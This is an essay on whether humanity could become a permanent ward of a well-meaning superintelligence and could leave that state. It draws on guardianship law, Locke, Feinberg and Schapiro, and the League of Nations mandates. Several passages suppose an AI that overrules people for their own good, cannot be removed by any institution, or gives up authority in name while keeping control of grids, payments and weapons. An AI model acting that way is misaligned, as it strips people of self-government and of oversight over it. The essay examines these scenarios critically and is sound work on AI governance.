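# Permanent wardship under superintelligent AI and whether humans could leave it

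## What it would mean for humanity to be a ward

A ward is a person whose decisions someone else, the guardian, may lawfully make or override for the ward's own protection. Parents have this authority over young children, and courts give it to relatives or professionals over some adults, such as people with advanced dementia. The two cases can look alike from day to day, but parents' authority ends when the child grows up, while an adult whose doctors expect no recovery may remain a ward until death.

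If AI systems became far more capable than people at nearly everything and took over looking after them, humanity as a whole might become their ward. Governments might hand over authority deliberately, or AI systems might gradually gain it as people came to rely on them to make better decisions. Either way, it would matter whether people could ever leave the wardship, and how bad it would be if they could not.

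### The legal terms

*Guardianship Definitions and Types* describes guardianship as a relationship under US state law in which a court gives one person or organisation the duty and the power to make personal or property decisions for another person. The Nebraska Judicial Branch's *What is a guardian and what is a ward?* says that guardians must act in the ward's best interests, consider the ward's wishes and never serve themselves. It also warns that an adult under full guardianship may no longer be able to arrange medical care, manage money or decide whether to marry.

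An eighty-year-old woman has dementia so advanced that she cannot understand her own bills, so a court appoints her son as her guardian and she becomes his ward. He consents to her hip operation, pays her rent from her account, and refuses to let her give her savings to a telephone salesman she has grown fond of. His power matters most in the decision about her savings, because there he overrules something she wants. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Guardianship* explains that he would be called a conservator in California and a curator in Louisiana, but the difference in title doesn't matter here.

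Capacity is the ability to understand, weigh and make a decision well enough to be left in charge of it. A man considering heart surgery has capacity if he can understand the risks, weigh them against what he wants from his remaining years, and decide, even if his surgeon thinks the decision is foolish. If he cannot keep the risks in mind long enough to compare them, he may lack capacity for that decision but still be able to choose where to live. *What is the definition of guardianship?*, from the elder-law attorneys' association NAELA, lists four things that American states generally test for in some combination: a medical condition, an inability to care for oneself or manage finances, difficulty in receiving and evaluating information, and a likelihood of harm if no guardian steps in.

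All four concern the ward, not how the ward compares with the guardian. No judge puts a man under guardianship merely because his daughter is better with money. Political theorists use "guardianship" for a different claim, that people of superior knowledge should govern everyone else. The political scientist Robert Dahl rejected this claim partly because no identifiable group of humans has ever had the knowledge and virtue it requires. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, points out that a superintelligence might appear to meet the knowledge requirement, which would remove one of Dahl's main reasons for rejecting the claim. A case for AI guardianship could therefore start from either human incapacity or machine superiority, which are separate arguments.

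Superintelligence here means an AI system, or a population of them, far more capable than any human or human institution at nearly every cognitive task. The legal scholar Chesterman (2026), in *From Slaves to Synths?*, defines it slightly more strictly, as surpassing human cognition in every domain. A system that could draft a national budget better than the finance ministry, design drugs better than the drug companies and argue cases better than lawyers would be well on the way to meeting either definition. Forecasts of when superintelligence might arrive differ by decades. Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, expects early forms within a couple of years, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Altman Sees Superintelligence Arriving in a Couple of Years* (2026). A 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which Rost cites, gave a median date of 2047 for an even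 chance of high-level machine intelligence, a lesser milestone, but the survey predates most of the recent progress.

### Dependence, subordination and wardship

Dependence, subordination and wardship can occur separately, but people who worry about "depending on AI" tend to mix them up. Dependence is needing another's help, and subordination is being under another's power. Wardship is a legal status in which someone else has the authority to decide for a person and must use it for that person's benefit.

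A diabetic who would die without insulin depends on the company that makes it, but she is not subordinate to that company. It cannot tell her whom to marry, and if it treats her badly she can usually buy from another. Her dependence can turn into subordination if a sole supplier starts to attach conditions. A shopkeeper who pays a gang not to break his windows is subordinate without being dependent. He needs nothing from the gang, which lives off him, but it has power over him that no law gives it.

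Wardship does not require much dependence either. The eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone wrote that "husband and wife are one person, and the husband is that person". A wife who was better at business than her husband would have had the same legal standing as any other wife. Chesterman quotes Blackstone's line in tracing how slaves, women and indigenous peoples came to be recognised as full persons in law, a change he attributes to political struggle and changing moral sentiment rather than to new facts about the people concerned. Legal dependants have often been capable adults, so wardship is poor evidence of incapacity.

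Wardship always involves some subordination, since a guardian who could never overrule the ward would only be an adviser. Lawful authority and the duty of care distinguish it from the shopkeeper's case, though whether they distinguish it enough is disputed. Some philosophers hold that a person is dominated whenever someone else has the power to interfere in her choices without her control, even if that power is never used. Robert Sparrow has argued that even a friendly superintelligence would be humanity's master in this way.

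Most present reliance on AI is either dependence or delegation, not wardship. Parliaments let central banks set interest rates, and nobody thinks this makes citizens wards of the bank. According to Rost, such delegation works because those who delegate can monitor the agent, judge its performance and take the job back. A superintelligent agent could reverse this relation, because it would understand the people who appointed it far better than they understood it. If they could neither follow what it does nor dismiss it, they would be close to being its wards, even if its founding document didn't call them that.

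How many people this would affect depends on who delegates. *three thoughts on civilisational handoff*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, uses "handoff" for putting AIs in charge of decisions that matter to civilisation, and notes that a single AI company, a government, a coalition of governments, or humanity as a whole might do it. A company that lets AI run its research does not make anyone a ward by doing so. A handoff by humanity as a whole corresponds to a wardship of humanity, although a handoff by a few powerful governments could have much the same effect on people elsewhere, who would have had no say.

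### What counts as leaving

Exit is the end of the guardian's authority and of its uncontrolled power to override the ward. The ward may remain dependent after exit. A woman of thirty eats food that strangers grew and takes medicines she could not make or fully understand. She is still a free adult because she can turn down the treatment, find another doctor or ignore the advice, and her refusal holds. People who relied on superintelligent systems for their energy, medicine and science could also be out of wardship if their refusals held. This definition does not require humans to become as clever as the machines, although it may turn out that nothing less would make their refusals hold.

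*Guardianships and Conservatorships* explains that legal guardianship ends completely, in what we can call full exit, when a court finds it is no longer needed or when a child comes of age. But a guardian may hold only some of the possible powers, so a judge can also return them one at a time. A man recovering from a brain injury might get back the right to choose his home and his doctors while his sister continues to manage a large inheritance. Similarly, humanity might permanently regain control over family law, schooling and town planning while a superintelligence kept a veto over the making of new pathogens. This division might be a stage towards full exit or the permanent settlement.

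Exit can also be in name only, with the legal status gone but the guardian's power to override intact. Suppose the judge restores all of the man's rights, but his sister still owns the house he lives in, knows his bank passwords and opens his post. A superintelligence could likewise resign its office while still running the power grid, the payment systems and the weapons. Parliaments would sit again, but their votes would stand only because the former guardian let them.

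One of Rost's conditions for any AI in a governing role is a good test here. Identifiable human institutions must hold the authority to override or dissolve the arrangement, and using that authority must not require abilities they lack. A constitution can easily give institutions this authority, but ensuring that they can use it is harder, because a right to dismiss the guardian is worth little if only another superintelligence could enforce it.

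Exit can also be in name only if people no longer know how to use the authority they get back, as may happen after they have let a guardian decide everything for two generations. The LessWrong essay calls the return of authority "handback" and concludes that people would have to maintain their skill at making decisions during the period when they seemed to need it least.

### When the loss is permanent

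*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) offers a usable definition of permanence. The paper traces the separate ways things could go wrong and identifies which safeguards would have to fail in each. It distinguishes three final outcomes, which are human extinction, a collapse of civilisation with no recovery, and permanent human disempowerment. Humanity is permanently disempowered if it loses both meaningful influence over where civilisation is heading and any realistic means of ever regaining that influence. This could happen while people remained numerous and prosperous. Dependence alone does not qualify, nor does temporary delegation or a temporary interruption of control.

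In their account, meaningful influence requires that people can in practice use their institutions to shape the important objectives, challenge decisions and revise the arrangements under which AI operates. This is a fairly modest standard, because people don't have to supervise every action or understand every component. They could lose this influence while still holding office, so formal authority doesn't prove that they have it.

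Sienicki and Sienicki put the two losses into separate quantities. The first, *H*, stands for how much effective influence humans have at a given time, from 0 (none) to 1 (strong). The second is a conditional probability:

*Q* = P(influence is preserved or eventually restored | *F*)

where *F* is whatever AI-driven process is under examination. A low *H* describes the present and a low *Q* describes the prospects, and neither implies the other. A toddler has an *H* close to 0 and a *Q* close to 1. Someone in the early stages of an incurable dementia may have a much higher *H* than the toddler, since she still runs most of her own life, while her *Q* is near 0. A transitional wardship, one whose justification includes bringing the ward to independence, should look like the toddler's case. In a permanent wardship nobody expects an end and the ward has no realistic means of bringing one about.

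These quantities are aids to thought, and nobody can measure them. Sienicki and Sienicki call *H* conceptual shorthand without a calibrated scale. They leave open how influence is spread among people, so a world in which a few thousand humans kept all of it might still score well. They also insist that a low estimate of *Q* does not show that wardship is permanent. Showing permanence requires evidence about why restoration would stay out of reach. Duration alone is weak evidence, because a wardship could last a century and still be temporary, or be permanent from the start if the means of ending it were lost then.

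Permanent wardship is narrower than permanent disempowerment, because a ward has a guardian with a duty of care. Humans could also lose their influence through a long series of individually sensible delegations, with nobody looking after them. Sienicki and Sienicki count disempowerment as an existential catastrophe only if the loss is extensive enough to curtail humanity's future potential, and they admit that this is partly a value judgement. Someone who believed that a safe and contented humanity had fulfilled its potential could accept every fact about a permanent wardship and still deny that anything terrible had happened.

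### A guardian that means well

From here on, the assumption is that a superintelligence acts for people's benefit and is good at it. Nobody goes hungry, most diseases have cures, and wars do not start. The AI consults people, explains its reasons as far as they can follow them, and lets them have their way in most things. When it judges that they are about to do themselves serious harm, it stops them, and no human institution can prevent this. Much AI safety research is about the hard question of whether anyone could build such a system, rather than one that would kill or exploit people. If someone could, people would survive, and the remaining question is what standing they would have under an AI that took excellent care of them. The AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton has offered a mother's care for her baby as a hopeful model of this relationship. The assumption is generous, perhaps wildly so,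 but it helps identify objections that giving the AI better motives would not answer.

### Refusing to enter

Some people would not accept wardship on any terms. On 30 November 2026 Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, published a statement rejecting it, *People must remain in control of the future*. The statement opens with the belief that AI should maximise human empowerment and keep people in control of the future, and gives this as the reason both to keep building AI and to limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that they would rather go without superintelligence than reach it by a route that "surrenders humanity's control over its own future", and that they want every leading laboratory to make the same commitment.

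Their refusal extends to a well-meaning guardian. They argue that even if the AI were perfectly aligned with human interests, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). They propose limits that could loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, with each laboratory proving that its safeguards are adequate before it passes a threshold. Constantin notes that they do not specify where the first limit should sit, who would check compliance, or what would follow a breach. It is also unclear whether the commitment rules out a temporary wardship with a guaranteed end. A strict reading excludes any surrender of control, but a reading that emphasizes the word "future" might allow an arrangement that people could reliably end.

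EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that Altman has said discussions in Silicon Valley increasingly contemplate or even advocate handing control to AI, which he and Brockman consider a "terrible idea". Senior figures at other AI companies also want people to keep control, but they see different dangers. EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society's Future* (2026) reports that Dario Amodei of Anthropic is content for AI to work independently on bounded jobs such as designing cancer drugs, but denies that efficiency or safety would legitimize its decisions about how societies are governed. In the terms used above, he accepts dependence but rejects wardship. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, worries less about consent and more that AI systems that build their own successors without human help could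 advance beyond people's ability to steer them.

If Wang is right, refusing to hand over control protects people only from a wardship they would have entered by choice, and does little about one that arrives without a moment of decision. Competition weakens that protection further, since a laboratory that holds back alone may leave others to build superintelligence, which is why OpenAI wants the limits to be shared. The early record is not encouraging. Free Press Journal's *'People Should Always Be In Control Of The Future'* (2026) relays a Washington Post report that leading companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, went on releasing more advanced models after public calls to slow down.

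## Childhood: guardianship justified by its ending

Geoffrey Hinton hopes that superintelligent AI could care for humans as a mother cares for her baby. A mother's authority over her child normally ends when the child grows up. Few adults consider their own childhood wardship an injustice, even if their parents were strict, partly because it ended. Anyone who defends wardship under superintelligence on the same grounds has to explain how it would end too.

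### Locke's argument

The classic account of why parents may rule their children, and why they must stop, is chapter 6 of John Locke's *Second Treatise of Government* (1689). Locke was writing against Sir Robert Filmer, who derived the absolute power of kings from the power of fathers. He therefore needed an explanation of parental power that made it real but temporary. In modern terms, his argument runs roughly as follows:

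1. A young child cannot yet judge well enough to direct her own life.
2. In the ordinary course of growing up, she will become able to.
3. If everyone left her to herself in the meantime, she would come to serious harm.
4. Her parents owe her care, and an upbringing that makes her able to judge for herself.
5. They cannot provide these without sometimes overruling her.

Therefore her parents may overrule her for her own good, but only until she can judge for herself.

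In Locke's argument, a parent's power comes from the duty to raise the child, so a father who abandons his child loses his authority over her, and a foster-father who takes her in acquires it. The authority ends once the child's education is finished. Grown children still owe their parents honour and support, perhaps for life, but not obedience. A superintelligence that had cured every disease could expect a great deal of gratitude but would still, by Locke's reasoning, have no right to command people.

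Superior wisdom gives no such right either. In Locke's account, a son becomes free when he reaches the maturity that made his father free, even if he is less clever than his father. In English law, this meant being able to know the law he lived under, which was presumed at twenty-one and in some cases sooner. Locke said that if anyone asked when his own son would be old enough to be free, he would answer "just when his monarch is of age to govern". Kings also grew up under nurses and tutors, and nobody expected them to outthink their tutors before they took the throne.

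Locke's argument does not easily justify putting adults under an AI guardian, because they have already met his standard. A defender of the guardianship would have to claim that technology has advanced so far beyond human understanding that a forty-year-old can judge its dangers no better than a toddler can judge those of a medicine cabinet. Even if that were true, it would show only that people cannot judge for themselves and would come to harm. The defender would still need the premise that they will grow out of it. Children mostly grow up without anyone having to invent a method, but people have no natural tendency to grow into an understanding of what a superintelligence does.

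Locke writes that people whose reason never develops are "never set free from the government of their parents". His argument for releasing children therefore also justifies keeping other people as wards for life. The two groups are treated differently because children are predicted to improve and the others are not.

Locke also describes wards who could leave but don't. In the earliest families, he supposes, grown children were used to their father's rule, trusted him, and had "no desire to be out of their pupilage". Fathers gradually became kings, which Locke attributes to the children's tacit consent because paternal right had ended when they grew up. But he admits that this consent was "scarce avoidable". People who had grown up under a kind and competent AI might consent in a similar way, and it would be hard to know how much their consent was worth.

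### Rights held in trust

Parents can also fail in their duty while keeping a child fed and safe. The American philosopher Joel Feinberg tried to explain how in his 1980 essay on "the child's right to an open future". *The Foundation of the Child's Right to an Open Future* (Millum, 2014) sets out his scheme. Adults and children share some rights, such as the right not to be assaulted. Children have others because they depend on adults, such as a right to food. Feinberg added rights-in-trust, which are like an adult's rights of free choice except that someone has to save them for the child until she can use them. A two-month-old baby cannot walk down the pavement, but someone who cut off his legs would already have violated his right to do so.

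Schooling is a harder case. In *Wisconsin v. Yoder* (1972), the US Supreme Court allowed Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade, at about fourteen, and train them for life on a farm. Suppose a girl who left school this way decides at twenty-five to become a doctor. She has the same right to choose an occupation as any other adult, but she lacks the rest of high school and everything that builds on it, so her parents largely made the choice for her eleven years earlier.

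Bandman (2001), in *A Friendly Critique of a Child's Right to an Open Future*, points out that Feinberg accepted the ruling, though one might have expected him to side with the girl. Feinberg agreed with Justice White that the difference between eight and ten years of school was minor for the child but might be crucial to the survival of the Amish sect. Justice Douglas thought the children had a right to be heard, since one of them might want to be a pianist or an astronaut. Bandman agrees with Douglas and asks how many children who leave at that age ever resume their studies, but he has no figure. The number matters because missing two years of school is an inconvenience for people who can make them up at twenty, but may settle what people do for the rest of their lives if they never make them up.

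Millum's more basic objection is that if every adult liberty has a matching right in trust, parents must keep open everything an adult might permissibly choose. Feinberg does write in places of "as many open opportunities as possible". But then a mother violates her son's rights if she takes a good job in a city where the school has no music lessons, which is hard to believe. A right to some reasonable range of options is more plausible, but Feinberg's argument gives no way to work out which options belong in it. It also doesn't follow from the adult's future right to choose that the child has a claim on that choice now. Respecting autonomy means respecting what someone decides, and a baby has not decided anything. The example of the legs obscures this problem, because cutting them off would wrong the baby today even if nobody expected him to walk.

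Millum's criticism leaves a narrower claim standing, which he thinks most philosophers accept: children are entitled to develop the capacity to decide for themselves.

### If humanity held such rights

If humanity as a whole had rights in trust, an AI guardian would be holding humanity's right to govern itself, and it could violate that right long before anyone was ready to take over. It might let the last people who could run a power grid or draft a constitution retire without successors. It might permanently divide up the resources of the solar system, a decision that a self-governing humanity would have wanted to make for itself. Neither would have to hurt anyone alive at the time. If the guardian had to keep every option open, it could hardly act at all, because most large projects rule out others. But even under the narrower claim, it would be wrong to let people's ability to decide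 weaken, however comfortable they were.

Someone would also have to enforce the trust. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Children's Rights* raises this problem about adults who choose on a child's behalf, along with the difficulty of knowing what the child would choose if she could. It suggests that the state could enforce the trust, but that would not help people whose institutions could not overrule their guardian.

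A deeper problem with the analogy is that no one has ever seen an adult humanity. Parents know roughly what they are raising a child to become because they are adults themselves and billions of children have grown up before. Humanity has only one history, and it is unfinished. If the guardian said that people were not ready, they could not point to another civilization that had been released at the same stage. The guardian would not be an adult human either, so "growing up" could not simply mean becoming like it.

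Children under guardianship also grow up to enjoy the freedom they were denied, but in a wardship that lasted two centuries, several generations would live and die as wards so that their descendants could be free. Wardship would also take away rights that many people already use. A woman of fifty may have been voting for thirty years, whereas a baby loses nothing when adults hold her future vote in trust.

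### A predicament to work out of

In *What is a child?*, the philosopher Tamar Schapiro (1999) tries to explain what about a child makes this difference. She observes that treating someone like a child is wrong on the face of it unless the person is one. She describes childhood as a predicament in which children do not yet have a settled will to order their desires, and adults have to help them "work their way out of childhood", as the philosophy-education organisation PLATO puts it in its summary. Play is part of this work because it lets children try on different selves.

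Schapiro's later article, *Childhood and Personhood* (2003), separates two often confused explanations of why adults may overrule children. One is that children choose badly. The other, which Schapiro defends, is that they cannot yet make choices that are fully their own, whether good or bad. She imagines a father who lets his two-year-old daughter pick her pyjamas but will overrule her if she insists on thin ones on a freezing night. If he forced his wife to change out of uncomfortable pyjamas, she would object that he was treating her like a child, and being right about the pyjamas would be no defence. Schapiro takes from Kant the idea that a person can step back from an impulse and ask whether it gives her a good reason to act. The daughter can do this only in part, so her father is mostly overruling an impulse when he stops her, whereas he would be overruling his wife herself if he stopped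 her.

This weakens the case for basing AI guardianship on the machine's better judgement. A superintelligence might choose better than any adult about almost everything, but the adults' worse choices would still be their own. However, Schapiro does not try to refute people who judge paternalism by its results, and they could accept the guardian for as long as the results were good. Franklin-Hall (2013) reports the usual objection to them in *On Becoming an Adult*, which is that ordinary adults are so imprudent that judging paternalism by its results would allow far more interference than liberals can accept. A superintelligence would make that problem much worse. Much of the disagreement is about whether people's authority over their own lives depends on their using it well.

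Schapiro thinks adults have to earn their authority even over real children. Without adults, a child would be at the mercy of instinct, so adult rule has to be better for her than that. Rule that is "benevolent but tyrannical or infantilizing" falls short because the child has an interest in coming to govern herself. Adults should also, as far as possible, rule her by principles she could one day adopt as her own, even if she can't follow them yet. An AI that kept people safe and happy but did nothing to help them outgrow it would fail this standard, even if people really were like children.

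### Why childhood ends on a birthday

The law in most places releases nearly all teenagers from guardianship at eighteen, without testing whether each one is competent. Franklin-Hall describes the standard view that age is only a proxy for competence, and he argues that it is a poor one after early adolescence. People between fourteen and eighteen already have the main mental abilities of adults, and one study he cites suggests that they are more averse to risk than young adults are. Many adults would also fail a test hard enough to hold back most sixteen-year-olds. Todres (2023) questions the single line at eighteen and notes that various areas of law already use different ages.

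An age rule misjudges many people, but only temporarily. A sixteen-year-old who is ready early has to wait two years, whereas someone who fails a badly designed test may keep failing it. A good test would be hard to design. Locke quotes the theologian Richard Hooker's remark that people can tell by common sense when someone has come to the use of reason more easily than the learned can determine it.

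The age rule also protects children from a guardian who would otherwise decide when they are ready. A father who needs his daughter's labour, or who likes being needed, has a motive to find that she is not ready. The Child Rights International Network (CRIN) advises anyone considering a minimum age to ask how parents might abuse their power without one, and who would assess capacity instead. Its example is a country with no minimum age for leaving school, where parents could keep a child at home to do chores. Under the age rule, the father's authority ends when his daughter turns eighteen, whether or not he thinks she is ready, and he generally has to persuade a court if he wants to keep it.

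A superintelligent guardian would probably be the best examiner available, but its own power would depend on the result. Setting a fixed date would mean the guardian didn't make the decision. But legislators can set adulthood at eighteen fairly sensibly because they know what eighteen-year-olds are like, and they have no such knowledge about humanity. The date might fall centuries too late or too early, and Locke thought that turning a child loose before he could reason meant abandoning him.

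Franklin-Hall thinks that age matters in its own right. He argues that interfering with someone who is just starting out intrudes less on her life as a whole than interfering with someone in the middle of hers, even if both have the same abilities. This argument is hard to extend to humanity, though it may appeal to people who think of humanity as a young species with millions of years ahead of it. Nobody knows how long humanity will last, and the argument is about a person who lives through the later stages herself, whereas a man of seventy has no later stage ahead of him, however young his species is.

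### People who never meet the standard

In *Disabling Intervention*, McDonough and Taylor (2021) criticise the usual defences of paternalism in education by considering the people Locke would keep as permanent wards. They argue that these defences assume a pupil who will develop the reasoning of a normal adult, so people diagnosed with an intellectual disability count as "unfinished adults" all their lives. The notion of mental age encourages this view, since a man of thirty with a supposed mental age of seven can seem to need what a seven-year-old needs. Schools often leave out citizenship and sex education for such pupils because they expect someone else will always decide for them, and this makes the pupils less able to run their own lives and more likely to stay dependent.

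McDonough's son Owen is twenty-five and is labelled as having a moderate to severe intellectual disability. He loves messaging his friends, spells carefully, and puts every word in capitals. His parents tried on and off for years to correct the habit. Then his uncle suggested that the capitals might help him tell words apart, and Owen does seem to read his own messages aloud more fluently than other people's. McDonough and Taylor admit that this explanation is speculative, and they do not oppose all paternalism. But if the uncle is right, two loving parents had been trying to train their son out of something that worked for him, because they were judging him by how other adults write.

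A defender of the usual view could reply that rationality doesn't require conventional capitalisation, and that a thoughtful teacher would see the sense in what Owen does. McDonough and Taylor answer that even careful accounts of children's interests, such as the philosopher Harry Brighouse's, rely on abstract reasoning and complex language, so Owen would still fall short. This is a good argument against making normal adulthood the whole purpose of guardianship, but it is a weaker answer to Locke's simpler point that someone who cannot see a serious danger coming may need another person to step in.

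With a superintelligent guardian, everyone might be in Owen's position. If the guardian defined adulthood by its own way of reasoning, no upbringing would make people adults, and an argument meant to free children would justify keeping all of humanity in childhood. McDonough and Taylor are drawn to an alternative from the philosopher Sigal Ben-Porath, who would have educators start from how children actually make decisions, rather than measure them against adults, and offer them a structured set of choices. On this approach, a ward who was never going to "grow up" could still claim more say over her life. McDonough and Taylor doubt that this is enough, though, because the educator still has to judge the child's actual abilities and can misjudge them for the same reasons as before.

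## Mandates and trust territories: who decided that a people was ready

After the First World War, the victorious powers took fourteen territories from Germany and the Ottoman Empire and ran them as guardians under the new League of Nations instead of annexing them. The territories were known as mandates, and some of their peoples were promised independence once they were ready for it. Their readiness ought to have been easier to judge than humanity's would be under a superintelligence, because there were already dozens of independent states to compare them with.

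### Mill's exception

The reasoning behind the mandates was older than the League. In *On Liberty* (1859), the philosopher John Stuart Mill argued that nobody may force an adult to do something merely for his own good. He excluded children from this rule, and for the same reason he excluded whole peoples. In societies he called backward, "the race itself may be considered as in its nonage", or legally a minor. Mill accepted despotism over such peoples if the despot aimed to improve them and succeeded. The exception no longer applied once a people could improve through free and equal discussion.

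Under Mill's condition, a despot who improved nobody would have no right to rule, but Mill did not say who would check whether a despot had improved anyone. He had recently retired after thirty-five years at the East India Company, which had governed much of India, and in 1858 he had drafted the company's own memorandum on the improvements it had made there.

Colonial governments gradually adopted the language of guardianship. According to the League of Nations' *The Mandates System* (1945), people who wrote about colonies came to accept, in theory and occasionally in practice, that subject peoples might claim independence once they were mature enough. In 1900 the President of the United States called the Filipinos "the wards of the nation".

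### Three classes of ward

The victors wrote this idea into Article 22 of the Covenant of the League of Nations, the League's founding treaty. The article applied to peoples "not yet able to stand by themselves", whose well-being and development were to be a "sacred trust of civilization". "Advanced nations" would exercise tutelage over them on the League's behalf and report to its Council every year.

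The drafters sorted the wards into three groups, soon known as A, B and C. The A mandates were former Ottoman lands: Iraq, Syria with Lebanon, and Palestine with Transjordan. The drafters provisionally recognised these communities as independent nations that would receive advice and assistance until they could stand alone. In the B mandates, such as Tanganyika and Ruanda-Urundi in Africa, the guardian governed directly, and the article set no point at which this would end. The C mandates were South West Africa and several Pacific island groups, which the guardian could run as part of its own territory.

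The reasons given for class C mandates included a sparse population, small size, distance from the centres of civilisation and nearness to the guardian's own territory. These have little to do with whether a people can govern itself. Similarly, a judge would have no good reason to put a woman under guardianship because she lived alone, far from town and next door to her guardian.

D. F. W. Van Rees, the Dutch vice-president of the League's Permanent Mandates Commission, maintained that every mandate was temporary and should lead to autonomy and then independence. But *The General Principles Governing the Termination of a Mandate* (1932) quotes a draft from the mid-1920s in which the Commission had sounded less sure, mentioning a mandate's ending or passing to another power, "however improbable this may be".

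### The conditions of 1931

For ten years the League had no agreed test of readiness. It wrote one because Britain, Iraq's guardian, announced in 1929 that it would recommend Iraq for League membership in 1932. The Council then asked the Commission what general conditions a people should meet before a mandate ended. In June 1931 the League of Nations' Commission replied that fitness to stand alone was "a question of fact and not of principle", and that the territory must have:

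1. a settled government, with an administration that could keep essential services running;
2. the ability to maintain its territorial integrity and political independence;
3. the ability to keep the peace throughout its territory;
4. enough money for the ordinary needs of government;
5. laws and courts that gave equal and regular justice to everyone.

The new state also had to guarantee that it would protect minorities, freedom of conscience and the work of foreign missionaries, preserve foreigners' legal privileges, and honour debts, acquired rights and treaties from the mandate period. Most of these guarantees protected outsiders. The Council approved the Commission's conclusions, as the Jewish Telegraphic Agency reported in *League of Nations Council and Palestine*.

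Many independent states would have struggled to meet the conditions on this list. Ethiopia and Austria both belonged to the League in 1931, and both had lost their independence to stronger neighbours by 1938. Nobody had proposed putting them under guardianship for failing the second condition.

The list also left out whether the inhabitants wanted to be free. Van Rees thought the Council could end a mandate only if the country holding it asked, and the inhabitants had little chance to ask for themselves. The League of Nations' *Minutes of the Twentieth Session* (1931) record that the chairman turned away a petition against French rule in Syria and Lebanon because its purpose was incompatible with the mandate. The subcommittee that first worked on the general question had members from the Netherlands, Switzerland, Spain and Portugal. None of these countries held a mandate, but the Dutch and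 the Portuguese ruled large colonial empires, and no member came from a mandated territory.

### Iraq takes the test

By the time the Commission examined Iraq, Britain had already promised unconditionally to support its admission in 1932. Its original promise, made in 1927, depended on Iraq making satisfactory progress. Bentwich writes in *The Termination of the A Mandates* (1933) that the conditional promise did not satisfy national feeling in Iraq, and that Britain removed the condition two years later.

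Britain did have evidence of progress. According to figures Bentwich gives from Britain's report to the League, the number of senior British officers in the Iraqi administration fell from 364 in 1920 to 118 in 1931, and forty-six people had held office as ministers. In 1930 the British High Commissioner, Sir Francis Humphrys, commented on only 9% of the 450 resolutions that Iraqi ministers sent him.

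The League of Nations' *Minutes of the Twenty-First Session* (1931) record that the Commission went through its conditions one at a time that autumn, from settled government to the courts. Its members were sceptical. Pierre Orts of Belgium had already said that the façade seemed good, but that he needed to know whether the building would stand without British support. He kept returning to a case in which a court had voted two to one to award houses in Baghdad to Shia claimants over members of the Bahai faith. The court's British president thought the decision a miscarriage of justice. The League Council had asked Britain in March 1929 to put it right, but this had still not been done more than two years later.

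William Rappard of Switzerland asked why the number of British judges was increasing if Iraq could stand alone. Humphrys said this was not a fair question, because foreigners were giving up special legal privileges and needed a transitional period. His answer explained the extra judges, but in giving it he also conceded that foreign governments did not yet trust Iraqi courts to meet the fifth condition by themselves.

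The Commission's members could not agree on who was responsible for the verdict. Van Rees said that only Britain could judge whether Iraq was ready, since the Commission knew only what Britain told it. He thought the Commission could say, at most, that it had found no sufficiently serious objection. Rappard answered that colleagues who denied the Commission's responsibility were implicitly admitting that its work was futile. Both had a point. The League had created an outside body to review the guardian's judgment, which is better than letting the guardian decide alone, but that body depended on the guardian for its information.

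### What Britain kept

Britain had a motive to judge Iraq ready for independence. The Wilson Center's *Getting Out of Iraq in 1932*, which introduces a talk by the historian Susan Pedersen, explains that Britain kept crucial economic concessions and military rights, and escaped irritating international scrutiny, by coming to terms with Iraqi nationalist leaders. Ending the mandate ended both the League's supervision of Britain and Britain's duties to Iraq.

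On 3 October 1932 the League's Assembly voted unanimously to admit Iraq, the only mandate to become an independent state under the League. A treaty signed in 1930, which took effect when Iraq was admitted, let Britain keep air bases at two places for twenty-five years and troops at two others for five. Bentwich, who was broadly optimistic about Iraq, compared the result to the relation between client and suzerain states in the Middle Ages. History Today's *Creating Iraq's Military State* says true sovereignty "remained elusive". In 1941, after a coup brought a hostile government to power in Baghdad, Britain invaded, and its troops stayed until 1947. Iraq was no longer a ward in law and had gained real control over much of its domestic government, but Britain could still override it on the matters Britain cared about most.

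The Commission's fears for minorities also proved justified. Kurds, Assyrians and others had petitioned to be protected once the British left, and Iraq gave the League a formal declaration guaranteeing their rights. In August 1933 Iraqi soldiers massacred Assyrian villagers in and around Simele, killing hundreds and possibly thousands. A longer mandate would not necessarily have protected them. Britain had recruited Assyrians as soldiers to help it police Iraq, which was one reason other Iraqis resented them.

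No other mandate went through the same examination. When the League dissolved itself in 1946, its Assembly welcomed the independence of Syria, Lebanon and Transjordan, although the Commission had never tested any of them and had not met since 1939.

### A guardian that tried to keep its ward

South West Africa, now Namibia, was a C mandate under South Africa. In 1946 South Africa asked the United Nations, the League's successor, for permission to absorb the territory. The General Assembly refused, and South Africa then refused to place the territory under the UN's new trusteeship system, which took over all the other remaining mandates except Palestine. The International Court of Justice advised in 1950 that South Africa could not change the territory's status on its own. South Africa kept control and extended apartheid, its policy of racial separation, to the people it was responsible for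 looking after.

In October 1966 the General Assembly terminated the mandate because it found that South Africa had failed in its duties and had in effect disavowed the mandate, not because it found that the inhabitants had become ready. This reasoning is close to Locke's argument that a father who abandons his child loses his authority over her. In 1971 the Court advised that South Africa's presence was illegal and that it had to withdraw immediately. Namibia became independent on 21 March 1990, more than twenty-three years after South Africa had lost the legal right to govern it.

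The UN had the standing to dismiss South Africa as guardian of South West Africa, and a humanity under AI guardianship might have no outside body with that standing. But the UN had no means of its own to remove South Africa, which controlled the territory's police, army and borders. Other pressures eventually made South Africa leave.

### Dropping the question

By the time it ended South Africa's mandate, the General Assembly had rejected the idea that a people had to be ready before becoming independent. Resolution 1514, adopted on 14 December 1960, declared that inadequate political, economic, social or educational preparedness "should never serve as a pretext for delaying independence". Eighty-nine states voted in favour, none voted against and nine abstained. The abstainers included Britain, France, Belgium, Portugal and South Africa, which all still ruled other peoples.

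The rest of the resolution makes it difficult to read the sentence as leaving room for true reasons, even though a pretext is a false one. The Assembly also called for immediate steps to transfer all powers to dependent peoples, without conditions or reservations and in accordance with their freely expressed will. It was now asking what a people wanted instead of whether they could govern themselves.

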